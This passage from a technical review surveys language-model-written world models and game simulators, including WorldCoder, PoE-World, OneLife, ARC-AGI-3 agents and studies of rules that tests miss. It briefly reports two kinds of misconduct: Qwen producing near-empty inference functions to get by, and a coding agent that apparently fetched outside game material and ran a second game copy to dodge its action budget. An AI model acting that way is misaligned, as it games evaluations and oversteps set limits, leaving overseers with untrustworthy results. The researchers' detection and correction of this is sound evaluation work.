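Training helped, but the overall score makes the programs look better than they are. Most of the score comes from valid code and consistent behaviour, which a simulator of the wrong game could also have. The trained model passed only about one in seven of the rule scenarios, and neither it nor GPT-4o passed any in gin rummy.

Hidden information was the hardest part. Qwen often left the inference function almost empty, sometimes with a comment that the real logic was too complicated, so Serapio and colleagues penalized empty versions. They did not test how well an agent plays with any of these simulators.

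## Writing a world model while exploring an unfamiliar environment

An agent in an unfamiliar environment gets no rules, unlike Gemini in the experiments with board and card games, which received a description of each game before it wrote any code. The agent has to act to find out what its actions do, which objects matter and sometimes what the goal is. Its record covers only what it has tried, and each trial takes time or may end the game.

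### WorldCoder's two conditions

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, describe an agent that writes a Python model of its world while acting in it. A state is a set of objects, each with a type, a position and other properties, such as whether a door is locked. GPT-4 writes one function that predicts the next state and another that computes the reward for a goal stated in English. The acceptance test has two conditions:

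- The program must reproduce every transition and reward recorded so far.
- According to the program, some sequence of actions must lead from the starting state to the goal and earn a positive reward.

When a transition contradicts the program, GPT-4 debugs the program, much as Gemini revised game simulators that failed a unit test. The second condition, called optimism, drives exploration. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key, and the agent has never earned a reward. A program that predicts no reward for anything fits the record but gives the planner nothing to aim for. That program fails the optimism condition, so GPT-4 has to guess at a reward the agent could reach, such as one for touching the key. The agent goes to the key, gets no reward and adds this to its record, but it is now closer to opening the door.

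Tang and colleagues prove that an agent with an optimal planner reaches the goal within

D × (K + 1)

actions, provided that the true rules are among the programs it considers. D is the longest distance between any two states, counted in actions along the shortest path. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which each is independent of the rest, meaning that some program gets that one wrong and all the others right. Every failed plan exposes an error in the current program, at a cost of at most D actions, and this can happen at most K times.

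The bound is weak if the agent can write any Python program. There is always a program that memorises every transition except one, so K can be as large as the number of state-action pairs, and the agent might have to try nearly all of them. The agent learned much faster than that in the experiments, probably because GPT-4 writes the kinds of rules that games usually have.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent built a working model from its first 50 actions. The GPT-4 calls cost about $15, and the agent could then play without making any more. Deep reinforcement learning needs over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included text about Sokoban, but GPT-4 solved only 15% of basic levels when it chose the moves itself. The agent also learned a modified version with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks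 them.

Optimism made little difference in Sokoban, which gives frequent rewards. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, where rewards are rare, the agent received no reward without optimism. With optimism, it typically completed a task in its first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps.

Both conditions hold as soon as the program fits the record and contains a route to the goal. After that, the agent explores only through occasional random actions, so it can miss a better route or a rule it hasn't encountered. Tang and colleagues also assume that an action in a given state always has the same result, so the program can't fit a record that includes random events such as dice rolls or wandering monsters.

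### Building a model from many small rules

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replace the single program with hundreds of small ones. Each describes one regularity, such as that touching a skull kills the player. A language model writes them from short stretches of recorded play, and the system combines their predictions. For one attribute of one object, such as its horizontal speed, the probability of a value v is

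p(v) ∝ p₁(v)^θ₁ × p₂(v)^θ₂ × …

where pᵢ is the prediction of rule i and θᵢ is its weight. A rule that doesn't mention the attribute gives every value the same probability, which leaves the result unchanged.

Suppose a zombie is standing to the right of the player. One rule predicts that it will approach the player, with an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of moving right. Another predicts that it will approach a tree, with a 30% chance of left and 70% of right. If both rules have a weight of 1, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.24 for left and 0.14 for right, which normalize to a 63% chance of moving left. If zombies ignore trees in the recorded data, fitting the weights reduces the second rule's weight to 0, and the chance of moving left becomes 80%. PoE-World then deletes rules whose weights are close to zero.

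The system can therefore discard a wrong rule without rewriting the rest. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared WorldCoder and PoE-World on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map and fire bullets, which the game doesn't allow. PoE-World's program had over 4,000 lines and correctly represented how platforms and ladders limit movement.

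PoE-World and WorldCoder both started from a demonstration that lasted less than a minute and earned no reward, then practised for at most 3,000 steps. PoE-World's planner reached the key in the original game and in a rearranged version for which it had seen no demonstration. WorldCoder's planner never reached it, and neither did PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in 20 million steps. In Pong, PoE-World lost by about 12 points on average, while PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps.

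In *Montezuma's Revenge*, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly in only 31% of random test frames. It also learned constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. Without these constraints, accuracy barely changed (30%), but the planner succeeded in two of nine attempts instead of five.

People still chose part of the abstraction in PoE-World. The language model chose the rules but not the objects they describe. PoE-World reads each frame as a list of objects with positions and speeds, and the researchers had to adapt the software that extracts them by hand for each game.

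*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar product of rules in a larger and more random world. Its system, OneLife, gets a single episode in a survival game with zombies, mining and crafting, and receives no rewards or goals. A player that moves at random dies too soon to see much of the game, so a language model is told to explore and discover as many mechanics as possible. The researchers tell it that such games have hostile creatures and materials to collect, but they don't give it specific rules, such as that zombies chase the player.

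In OneLife, a language model writes a law with a precondition and an effect for every change in the recorded states. A law is used in the calculation only when its precondition is true. When OneLife fits the laws' weights, each transition affects only the laws that made a prediction about it.

To test the world model, Khan and colleagues mixed each true next state with 6 to 10 altered ones that break a rule of the game, for example by letting the player craft a tool without the materials. The model then ranked all of these states by probability. The mean reciprocal rank in the table is 1 if the true state always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

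| World model | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% | 0.32 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.26 |
| OneLife's laws, weighted by PoE-World's method | 10.8% | 0.35 |
| OneLife's laws, without learned weights | 13.0% | 0.43 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.48 |

OneLife did best but still ranked the true state first less than one time in five. It was more successful at comparing plans. In each of three scenarios, it simulated two hand-written plans, such as making a sword before fighting two zombies or attacking at once, and correctly identified the better one. However, random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, and OneLife didn't have to find a plan itself.

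PoE-World and OneLife both predict each attribute separately. If a trap closes at random and injures the player, their models can generate either the closed trap or the injury without the other.

### Abstractions imported from familiar games

In March 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of machine reasoning, announced ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels usually build on earlier ones. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it uses relative to people seeing the game for the first time, so exploratory actions lower the score.

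The first frontier models did very badly. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on games that ARC Prize keeps out of public view. ARC Prize also read through 160 replays and reasoning traces and found three common failures:

- The agent noticed what an action did locally but didn't work it into a correct rule for the whole game.
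- It imported an unsuitable abstraction from a familiar game.
- It completed an early level without learning a rule that carried over to later ones.

An abstraction drawn from background knowledge can determine which distinctions the agent looks for. For example, an agent that takes a coloured square for a Sokoban box will test whether it can push the square, but may never check whether the square's colour matters. Background knowledge can help a language model guess the rules quickly but also lead it to leave some out. WorldCoder's imaginary bullets may be another error caused by background knowledge, since many Atari games have bullets.

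### An agent that replays its own history

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an agent built to keep its assumptions explicit and test them. The paper appeared in May. The agent runs in Codex, an OpenAI program that lets a language model edit files and execute code. It maintains a Python model with functions that reconstruct the starting state from the first frame, update the state after an action and draw the result as a grid. It uses the model in four steps:

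1. After new observations, the agent revises the model.
2. In replay verification, a program runs every recorded attempt through the model and compares each predicted frame with the real one, cell by cell.
3. At regular points, a prompt tells the agent to simplify the model by replacing special cases with general rules.
4. The agent plans in the model. Another program carries out the plan in the model and the real game together, and stops at the first difference.

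With GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and had a mean action-efficiency score of 58%. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and averaged 41%. Each model played each game only once, and the results varied a lot. GPT-5.4 did better on some games, including one where it scored 50% and GPT-5.5 scored 9%.

Earlier versions of the test environment gave the agent ways to cheat. In one run, it apparently downloaded outside material about the game, and in another it seems to have started a second copy of the game to try moves without using its budget. Rodionov discarded those results, removed the game's name from the agent's environment and blocked general internet access.

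### Which parts of the agent matter

The May results don't show whether the agent needed the Python model, the simplification prompts or replay verification. In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions that add these parts one at a time:

- The text version keeps a written description of the game.
- The code version must also maintain a world model and a planner in Python, organised however it likes.
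- The simplification version adds the simplification prompts.
- The verification version adds replay verification, along with fixed function formats, templates and helper programs.

All four versions could write and run code. For example, the text version could use a short script to work out a route, but it didn't have to maintain a simulator. Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the mean score, with the number of unsolved levels out of 183 in brackets.

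| Model and effort | Text | Code | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (85) | 33.5 (92) | 30.6 (88) | 39.2 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (71) | 44.7 (73) | 53.1 (59) | 53.7 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (36) | 51.2 (53) | 58.4 (34) | 65.6 (22) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (17) | 69.7 (17) | 73.1 (14) | 74.8 (12) |

Results depended most on the language model and its effort level. The average over the four versions rose from 34 in the first row of the table to 73 in the last. Requiring a code world model did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the code version at both effort levels. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator diverts effort from solving the game.

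The simplification prompts raised the score in three settings and lowered it in the weakest one, where the agent may not yet have had a stable model to simplify. One prompt reads, "Remove distinctions that are not forced by evidence." An agent following it may discard a distinction that matters later, as the search that dropped the "HasSpace" predicate did. Another prompt describes the game's mechanics as very simple. This is good advice for these games, but it comes from a person who knows the benchmark.

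Replay verification, by contrast, keeps the world model from ignoring visible details, even those that have no effect on play, because the model has to reproduce every cell of the final frame after each action. If the agent can't explain a detail, it may patch the drawing, but the verifier prints a warning that the model is probably missing something. A match shows only that the model fits the attempts so far.

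The verification version ranked first in all four settings. Some of its leads were small, and a single game can change the mean by up to four points. In one game, it scored 86 with GPT-5.5 at high effort but 5 at extra-high effort. Still, if the four versions were equally good, the same one would come first in every setting only about one time in 64. Rodionov cannot attribute the advantage to replay alone, because this version also had the templates and fixed formats. It was also the most expensive version, with price-weighted token use 1.8 to 3.3 times that of the text version.

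The verification version kept its lead over the text version with a stronger model. Rodionov ran updated text and verification versions with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Version and effort | Score | Unsolved levels | Weighted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extra high | 92.3 | 5 | 32 |
| Verification, extra high | 99.0 | 0 | 91 |
| Text, maximum | 96.0 | 0 | 31 |
| Verification, maximum | 98.8 | 0 | 103 |

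At maximum effort, the text version completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Completing these games therefore did not require a compulsory simulator, simplification prompts or replay verification, though verification still saved some actions. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so its training data may have included material about them. Rodionov did not test any of the versions on held-out games.

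### Later results on held-out games

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's later tests of a newer model on games outside the public set. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with a different harness. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, ARC Prize prefers a simple harness because it makes a model's shortcomings easier to see and comparisons between models fairer. The 37-point difference suggests that keeping track of earlier reasoning matters a great deal in these games.

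ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra built compact symbolic world models of unfamiliar games, using logical rules for the mechanics and its own shorthand. These models are closer to Rodionov's text version than to a maintained simulator. ARC Prize didn't test Rodionov's agents, so it is unknown how much replay verification would help on held-out games, but near-perfect performance on those games no longer seems to require it.

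### Writing a policy straight from the source code

An agent that can read the code that runs its environment doesn't have to discover the rules. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) gave Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various environments. Codex wrote a program that maps observations directly to actions, then tested and revised it, with a limit of 1,600 episodes per task. The finished program ran without a language model and received the same observations as the reinforcement learning agents it competed with.

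These programs beat standard model-free reinforcement learning in 15 of 16 tasks. In a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door, Codex needed 1,789 steps of experience to reach an 80% success rate, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model. The approach did worse at learning precise movements from recordings, averaging 60 on nine simulated walking and running tasks, compared with 81 for the best conventional method.

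Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the source code. Codex still had each task's description and interface documentation. In the first four rows of the table, it could also test its programs in the environment, but in the kitchen tasks it had only a fixed set of recordings.

| Tasks | Measure | Without source | With source |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles (4 maps) | win rate | 91.5% | 96.2% |
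| Coordination between agents (4 tasks) | average return | −36.7 | −36.5 |
| Grid worlds (4 tasks) | success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Landing and walking (4 tasks) | average return | 195 | 212 |
| Kitchen, complete recordings | normalised score | 60.8 | 84.3 |
| Kitchen, partial recordings | normalised score | 40.9 | 96.2 |

When Codex could experiment, having the source code made little difference in most tasks. It improved the result in eight of the 16, worsened it in three and made no difference in five. But these benchmarks are public, so GPT-6 Astra could have been trained on their code and may have drawn on it even in the runs where the source was not provided.

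With fixed recordings, access to the source code made a large difference. Policies written from the partial recordings completed all four kitchen tasks in 92% of episodes with the source code, compared with 3% without it. The recorded rewards show that a task is finished but not which object it involved. Codex could learn this from the code and sort the recordings accordingly.

The method never requires Codex to build a simulator or a planner, so a capable agent doesn't always need a separate world model to act well. The state abstraction is implicit in the policy's conditions. In one StarCraft policy, for example, a unit normally retreats when the nearest enemy of a certain type is within 2.8 map units. The policy merges states that call for the same action, which was the loosest of the five conditions for merging. This is enough for acting but discards information that a planner would need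 for a different goal. Tang and colleagues describe the same trade-off between a policy, which can ignore details that don't affect its decisions, and a world model, which can serve many goals.

The policies were also sensitive to changes in what they observed. In the grid worlds, they succeeded every time with the original view of seven by seven cells. When Zhang and colleagues changed the view to five by five cells or to the whole grid, the success rate fell to between 0% and 11%. Codex then revised each policy once, using the source code as its world model and running no new trials, and the success rate returned to at least 98%. A robot in a real building has no such code, so it would need new experience or a model of its own to make the same repair.

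## World models that pass their tests and still mislead the planner

Developers often test a world model on random play, as they did for the game simulators that Gemini wrote. A planner visits different states, because it heads for positions that look promising and usually gets much further into a game than random moves would. The model can therefore lack a rule that matters only in those positions and still pass every test. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Javier Aguilar Martín, July 2026) measures how much such an omission can hurt the planner's results.

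### A tiebreak that random games rarely reach

The experiment uses a small chess variant that Lehrach and colleagues invented. Players move infantry, cavalry and a general on a five-by-five board, and win by capturing the opponent's general. A game that reaches 100 moves, counting both players' moves, is normally a draw, but Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces.

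The tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), because random players usually lose a general much earlier. According to the paper, it decides about half of the games between competent planners, but that figure looks too high. The tiebreak can only affect games that reach move 100, and in two other measurements in the paper, only 43% and 28% of planners' games did. That is still far more than the 3% to 7% of random players' games that went that long.

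The main comparison used two hand-written models that were identical except that one lacked the tiebreak. A planner using one of these models, with 600 simulations per move, played 2,400 games against a planner that had the true rules. Counting a draw as half a win, the planner won 49.5% of games with the tiebreak and 40.4% without it, a difference of 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7).

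The incomplete model was right about more than 98% of the states that its planner visited. It was wrong only about positions at the move limit with unequal numbers of pieces. These made up less than 1% of the total, but they decide who wins. As the limit approaches, a planner whose model lacks the tiebreak gains nothing by protecting an extra piece, because the model predicts a draw either way.

### The same failure in generated programs

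Hand-written models isolate the effect of one rule, but they don't show that a language model would produce such a program. Aguilar Martín therefore had GPT-5.4-mini write the simulator in 20 separate runs. In each run, it received a sample of random games and rules that omitted the tiebreak, and its program had to reproduce every recorded transition.

Nine of the 20 programs passed, but all nine won fewer games than the baseline. They won 34.5% of their games on average, which was 15.4 percentage points below the baseline, and the individual drops ranged from 11 to 19 points. Ten of the 20 samples included a game decided by the tiebreak, and no program passed on those samples. Of the ten samples without such a game, nine led to a program that passed, and in the remaining run GPT-5.4-mini got the ordinary rules wrong.

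As a control, GPT-5.4-mini also wrote 20 programs from the complete rules. All 20 passed and won 47.1% of their games, 2.4 points below the baseline, so most of the loss in the other group came from the missing rule. The generated programs without the tiebreak did worse than the hand-written model without it, which lost 9.1 points. Aguilar Martín suggests that generated programs have other imperfections too, but the control's 2.4-point deficit is less than half of that gap, so some of it remains unexplained.

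### Games where the test was good enough

Before adding the tiebreak, Aguilar Martín looked for the same failure in games with complete written rules and didn't find it. The games were tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, the original chess variant and Trike, in which players take turns moving a shared pawn. Two language models wrote 30 programs, and 23 passed the test. Those 23 were almost as accurate on the states their planners visited as on the test games, within 0.8 percentage points. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked a program on all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that a planner could encounter.

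Random testing can thus be adequate when the written rules are complete and random play reaches every important part of the game. However, the evidence is mostly the share of states on which the program agrees with the true rules, a measure that also failed to reveal the missing tiebreak. A small error that affects play could have gone unnoticed in every game except tic-tac-toe, where the check covered every state. The control with complete rules is better evidence because it measured results in play, and it found only a small loss.

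Rules that rarely matter in random games but are important to good players were also hard to find. Aguilar Martín tried six possible extra rules, mostly in Connect Four. Those that strongly affected planners' results decided at least 12% of random games, so even a modest test would include some of those games. A rule about four in a row in a corner decided only 3%, but it had a weak effect on planners. Aguilar Martín then designed the tiebreak to be both rare and important, so it shows that such rules are possible, but not how common they are.

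### How likely a test is to miss a rule

The calculation is the same as for the recorded corridor crossings. If a rule affects a random game with probability r, N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. If a program without the rule passes, the planner's performance falls by an amount called the play cost. The expected harm is therefore

harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N

For the tiebreak, r is 0.0253, so the chance that 40 test games miss it is 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 36%. Missing it loses 9.1 points in play, which makes the expected loss 3.3 points. Reducing the chance of missing the tiebreak to below 5% would take 117 random games.

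Aguilar Martín made the tiebreak more or less common by changing the move limit:

| Move limit | Random games decided by the tiebreak | Chance that 40 games miss it | Chance that 80 games miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 13% |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | 40% |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 59% |

r and N exactly determine the chance of missing a rule, but the play cost has to be measured in experiments. Aguilar Martín treats the play cost as roughly constant across move limits. Planners reached the limit in 18% of games when it was 30 moves, 24% when it was 60 and 28% when it was 100, but the samples were too small to show whether this increase is real.

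The loss in play also has an upper bound, which is the probability that the planner's search consults the model somewhere it is wrong. If two planners use the same random numbers, one with the true model and one with the faulty model, they make identical choices until a search reaches a state where the models disagree. Only games in which this happens can end differently. The bound includes states that the search considers but the planner never reaches in play, so a test that replays only the moves made can miss an error that influenced them.

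### When examples don't teach the rule

The formula describes rules that never appear in the test games, but a language model may also leave a rule out of the program when it does appear. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini the rules without the tiebreak, along with 40, 120 or 200 games. None of the 120 resulting programs included the tiebreak, although the chance that it never appears in 200 games is only 0.6%.

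Part of the problem was the software, which cut off the error messages and never showed the expected result. Aguilar Martín corrected this and repeated 12 of the runs with 200 games. All 12 programs still lacked the tiebreak, and nine had almost everything else right. When the written rules included the tiebreak, the language model implemented it on the first attempt.

Aguilar Martín concludes that the models were translating stated rules into code, not inferring unstated ones. A few runs with Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet had the same outcome. In one of them, Claude wrote that treating these games as draws already matched the specification. This suggests another explanation, that the written rules may have called such games draws and the models followed those rules over the contradictory examples. The ARC-AGI-3 agents worked out many rules without being given any, so the problem is not general.

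*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of written rules in a simulated software project whose state records the backlog, bugs and technical debt. Given the rules, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a program that predicted every test transition correctly. Given only recorded transitions, it wrote a program that got 43% right. A 30-billion-parameter model reproduced about 90% of the recorded transitions but got only 33% of the test transitions right.

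The researchers attribute the problem to the recordings. One rule creates bugs in proportion to the debt, but random actions rarely build up enough debt to reveal the proportion. In a related experiment, an algorithm had to identify the true rules among 108 candidates. It took about 11 steps on average when it chose informative actions, while random actions never identified the rules in two of the five cases. A few well-chosen actions would therefore be more useful than more recordings of the same kind.

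### A wrong belief that appears only at the end

The inference function, which estimates the hidden state in games such as poker, can also be wrong only in situations that tests rarely cover. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show that a faulty inference function can pass its tests and still make the planner lose every time.

Each player in Beacon has a secret type, 0 or 1. The players take turns until each has made eight moves. Every turn offers two moves, one that is safe for the player's type and one that loses immediately. The players then guess each other's type, and a player who is right wins if the other is wrong. The moves have already revealed the types, so two competent players both guess correctly and draw.

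A random player rarely survives all eight moves, so only about one random game in 65,536 reaches the guessing round. Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that is correct until that round and then reverses the opponent's type. It passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games but lost all 1,200 games against the correct version.

The fix was to replace one of the 2,000 test games with a game between trusted planners that used the true rules. That game reached the guessing round and exposed four errors, so the function failed the test. Another check, which explored the deepest positions first, found a mistake after 17 states. It was quick because Beacon has only one path to the end. The same search could take exponentially longer in a game with more branches.

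Testing on skilled play also gives a better guarantee. Suppose someone chooses an inference function before the test, and it makes a mistake in a share p of games. The chance that it passes N test games is (1 − p)^N, which is less than 5% if p is above about 3/N. Passing 2,000 random games shows, with 95% confidence, that the function fails in at most 0.15% of random games. In Beacon, that bound doesn't usefully limit the failure rate in skilled play. If half of the 2,000 games come from the trusted planner, passing shows with the same confidence that the function fails in at most about 0.3% of that planner's games.

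The guarantee covers only the kind of play that the trusted planner produces. It also requires a planner with the correct rules, and such a planner may not be available if the world model is being written because nobody has those rules.

Beacon proves that the failure can be total, but both the game and the faulty function are artificial. Aguilar Martín found little sign of the problem in two simplified poker games. In Kuhn poker, 80 random games almost certainly include all 12 situations a player can face. In Leduc poker at its usual betting limit, random play covered every situation that came up in a sample of competent play. Random games rarely include very long betting sequences, but good players mostly avoid them too.

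Checking transitions can't replace checking beliefs. In a version of tic-tac-toe where neither player can see the centre square, a generated program that left out this rule predicted every transition correctly, but only 2% of its descriptions of what a player could see were correct.

### Walls, stops and sticky patches

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, August 2026) extends the earlier work to continuous movement, using three hand-built tasks. It is not an independent replication, since the same person designed both studies.

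In one task, a cart can collect a small reward on the left or try to reach a large one on the right, behind a wall. If the planner's model omits the wall, the planner drives the cart right and keeps it pressed against the wall for the rest of the episode, because the model keeps predicting that the cart will get through. With the wall at position 8, this planner earned an average of 0.02, compared with 17.77 with the true model. Only 1.1% of random test runs touched the wall, so a set of 40 runs has about a 63% chance of never touching it.

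The harm also depends on how the planner searches. A second type of planner rarely simulated crossing the wall, so leaving the wall out of its model did almost no harm. This type can also miss real rewards because it rarely simulates reaching them.

Code can be exactly right everywhere except where a rule is missing, which is harder for a model whose predictions change smoothly. Suppose two models differ by η at some point, and neither model's output changes by more than L per unit of distance. They must then differ by more than ε everywhere within a distance of

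(η − ε) / 2L

The error therefore spreads to nearby states, where tests are more likely to detect it. A smooth model can still confine a large error to a small region, but only if its predictions change very quickly there.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote simulators for these tasks without being told about the obstacles. In the cart task, 20 independent samples happened not to include the wall. Every program written from those samples passed its tests, and every planner that used one of these programs got stuck. When the sample included an obstacle, the result depended on the obstacle's shape.

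The language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 runs for one-dimensional limits, such as the wall or an angle at which a pendulum stops, but never for the chess tiebreak. Aguilar Martín suggests that a sudden jump in the numbers is easier to learn from data than a symbolic game rule. In the cart recordings, for example, the position stops at exactly 8 and the speed drops to zero.

The language models recovered none of the two-dimensional regions in 156 runs. These regions were circular or square patches where a moving object gets stuck. For circles, the models most often wrote a straight boundary and treated everything beyond it as sticky.

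Aguilar Martín then gave GPT-5.4 part of the answer. The model found the exact radius in all 20 runs when it was told that the region was a circle and where its centre was. It never found the exact radius when told only that the region was a circle, although a simple least-squares fit recovered the centre and radius closely from 12 of those 20 samples. When the evidence covered more of the circle's edge, the fit worked on all 20 samples, but GPT-5.4 still failed on every one.

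The language model had no tool for fitting curves in this setup, and Aguilar Martín says that giving it one remains untried. A coding agent like the ones that played ARC-AGI-3 could run the fit itself, so the 156 failures may be due more to this setup than to the limits of current systems.

### Programs with invented limits

Two of the six one-dimensional failures were narrow patches that worked only near the recorded collisions, and the test rejected both. The other four passed, even though their programs had a nonexistent second stop on the opposite side in addition to the correct pendulum stop.

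Aguilar Martín found the extra stops by comparing the programs with the true rules across a dense grid of states. New random test runs caught only one of the four, because none of the runs for the other three entered the affected region. The check for missing rules didn't help either, because it covered only places where a real limit applies.

When a world model wrongly treats an action as impossible, the error can be hard to correct during use. The planner may never try the action, so it never collects evidence that the action is possible.

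Fresh test data can still be useful. Of 650 programs that scored perfectly on the sample used to write them, 40 failed a new test of the same size. In 39 of these, every error involved an obstacle that the program had left out or described wrongly.

### Exact code and a language model's own predictions

Despite these failures, code can support planning much better than a language model's step-by-step predictions. In September 2026, Schwoebel and colleagues tested this in the simulated software project. The planner looked ahead by trying every sequence of actions, then carried out the best first action under the true rules. Its score after 12 steps was the work shipped, minus the bugs and half the debt.

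| How the agent chose actions | Score | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps ahead, using generated code | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Three steps ahead, using the true rules | 7.5 | under 0.01 seconds |
| A simple rule of thumb, without looking ahead | 5.0 | under 0.01 seconds |
| Random actions | 3.8 | not reported |
| Two steps ahead, using a language model's predictions | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

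The agent that planned with the language model's predictions did worse than one that acted at random. But the comparison was uneven. The agent using the language model looked ahead only two steps, because three would have taken too long. When the software couldn't read one of the model's replies, the software assumed the action had changed nothing, and the researchers can't say how often this happened. The experiment also used a single small world and a small language model, and the researchers had built the software they were testing.

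The equal scores for the code and the true rules are less surprising because Schwoebel and colleagues had supplied the complete rules, and the generated program matched a hand-written version exactly. This fits Aguilar Martín's finding that agents play nearly as well with programs written from complete rules as with the true rules.

Their usual acceptance test is weaker than that comparison because it checks only that the program runs and preserves certain stated properties, such as a quantity never becoming negative. Every program written by a three-billion-parameter language model passed this test, but none implemented all the rules correctly. The seven-billion-parameter model's programs correctly predicted all test transitions with four interacting rules, but only 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen.

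When no correct version is available, developers can generate several programs and see where they disagree. In a test with 30 programs, Schwoebel and colleagues found that checking for departures from the majority caught every error with no false alarms. But this method, like the matches between five generated game programs, can't reveal a mistake that all the programs share, such as a tiebreak missing from the rules used to generate them.

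Another option is to limit how the planner uses untested predictions. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a system that stores observed facts separately from guesses. The system can use a guess to discard a plan, but it commits to a plan only if every precondition is an observed fact or follows from one. A wrong guess can therefore waste time or eliminate a good plan, but it can't make an impossible plan look possible. This protection depends on a complete list of preconditions, so it wouldn't help if "clear" were missing from the action for picking up a plate.

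## Building a small probabilistic model for each question

A game simulator can be reused for thousands of moves, but many questions come up only once. Someone choosing which rower to recruit from a few boat-race results has no rulebook and no recorded games to test a program against. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* that people answer such questions by building a small mental model for each one. Their Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA) imitates this by having a language model decide which variables matter and write a probabilistic program about them. A general algorithm then computes the answers.

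### Two approximations

An ideal reasoner would answer a question using everything it knows. If τ is the problem, K is all of the reasoner's background knowledge and A is the answer, it would compute P(A | τ, K). This is usually far too expensive, and most of K has no bearing on the question. The MSA therefore replaces K with a relevant subset K′, on the assumption that

P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | τ, K)

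It then builds a small model M from that subset and answers from the model alone:

P(A | M) ≈ P(A | τ, K′)

The two steps can fail separately. In the corridor example, the first fails if the English description leaves out wet floors. The second fails if the description mentions them but the program doesn't let them affect the reward. The first error is hard to measure because measuring it would require the answer based on all of K, which the system is designed to avoid computing.

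An earlier paper, *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023), used language models to translate sentences into probabilistic programs about tug-of-war matches, family trees, objects on a table and people's plans. In most of that work, the text stated the structure the program needed, whereas the MSA also has to supply what the text leaves out.

### From a match report to a program

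In one of the test stories, Kay beats Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war tournament but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits Kay's pulling from then on. The language model, Llama-3.1-70B, turns the story into a program in three steps, and an inference algorithm does the fourth:

1. Llama translates each report and question into a line of code. Kay's match becomes two conditions, that Kay pulled a muscle in match 1 and that Kay beat Avery in it. The code uses functions that don't exist yet.
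2. Llama describes the relevant variables in English and lists which ones depend on which. Here, an athlete's pull depends on strength, effort and any earlier shoulder injury. Llama writes eight such descriptions, and the system keeps the one with the best score.
3. Llama writes the full program in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic models, and defines the missing functions.
4. The algorithm runs the program many times, discards every run that contradicts the reports, and collects the answers from the rest. This is called rejection sampling.

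In simplified form, the part of the program about the injury looks like this:

```
injured(athlete, match) = true with probability 0.05
pull(athlete, match) = strength(athlete) × effort(athlete, match)
                       × (0.7 if injured in an earlier match, otherwise 1)
```

A program with variables only for strength and effort could not represent the remark about Kay's shoulder. Adding a variable for injury also changes what the program infers about the other athletes, because an unreported injury becomes another possible explanation for a surprising loss.

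The extra variable slows the computation. Kay is injured in match 1 in only 5% of runs, so collecting 500 usable runs would take 10,000 attempts on average even if the algorithm kept runs with the wrong winner. Wong and colleagues collected 1,000 usable runs per program for the simpler stories but only 500 for stories with a new remark.

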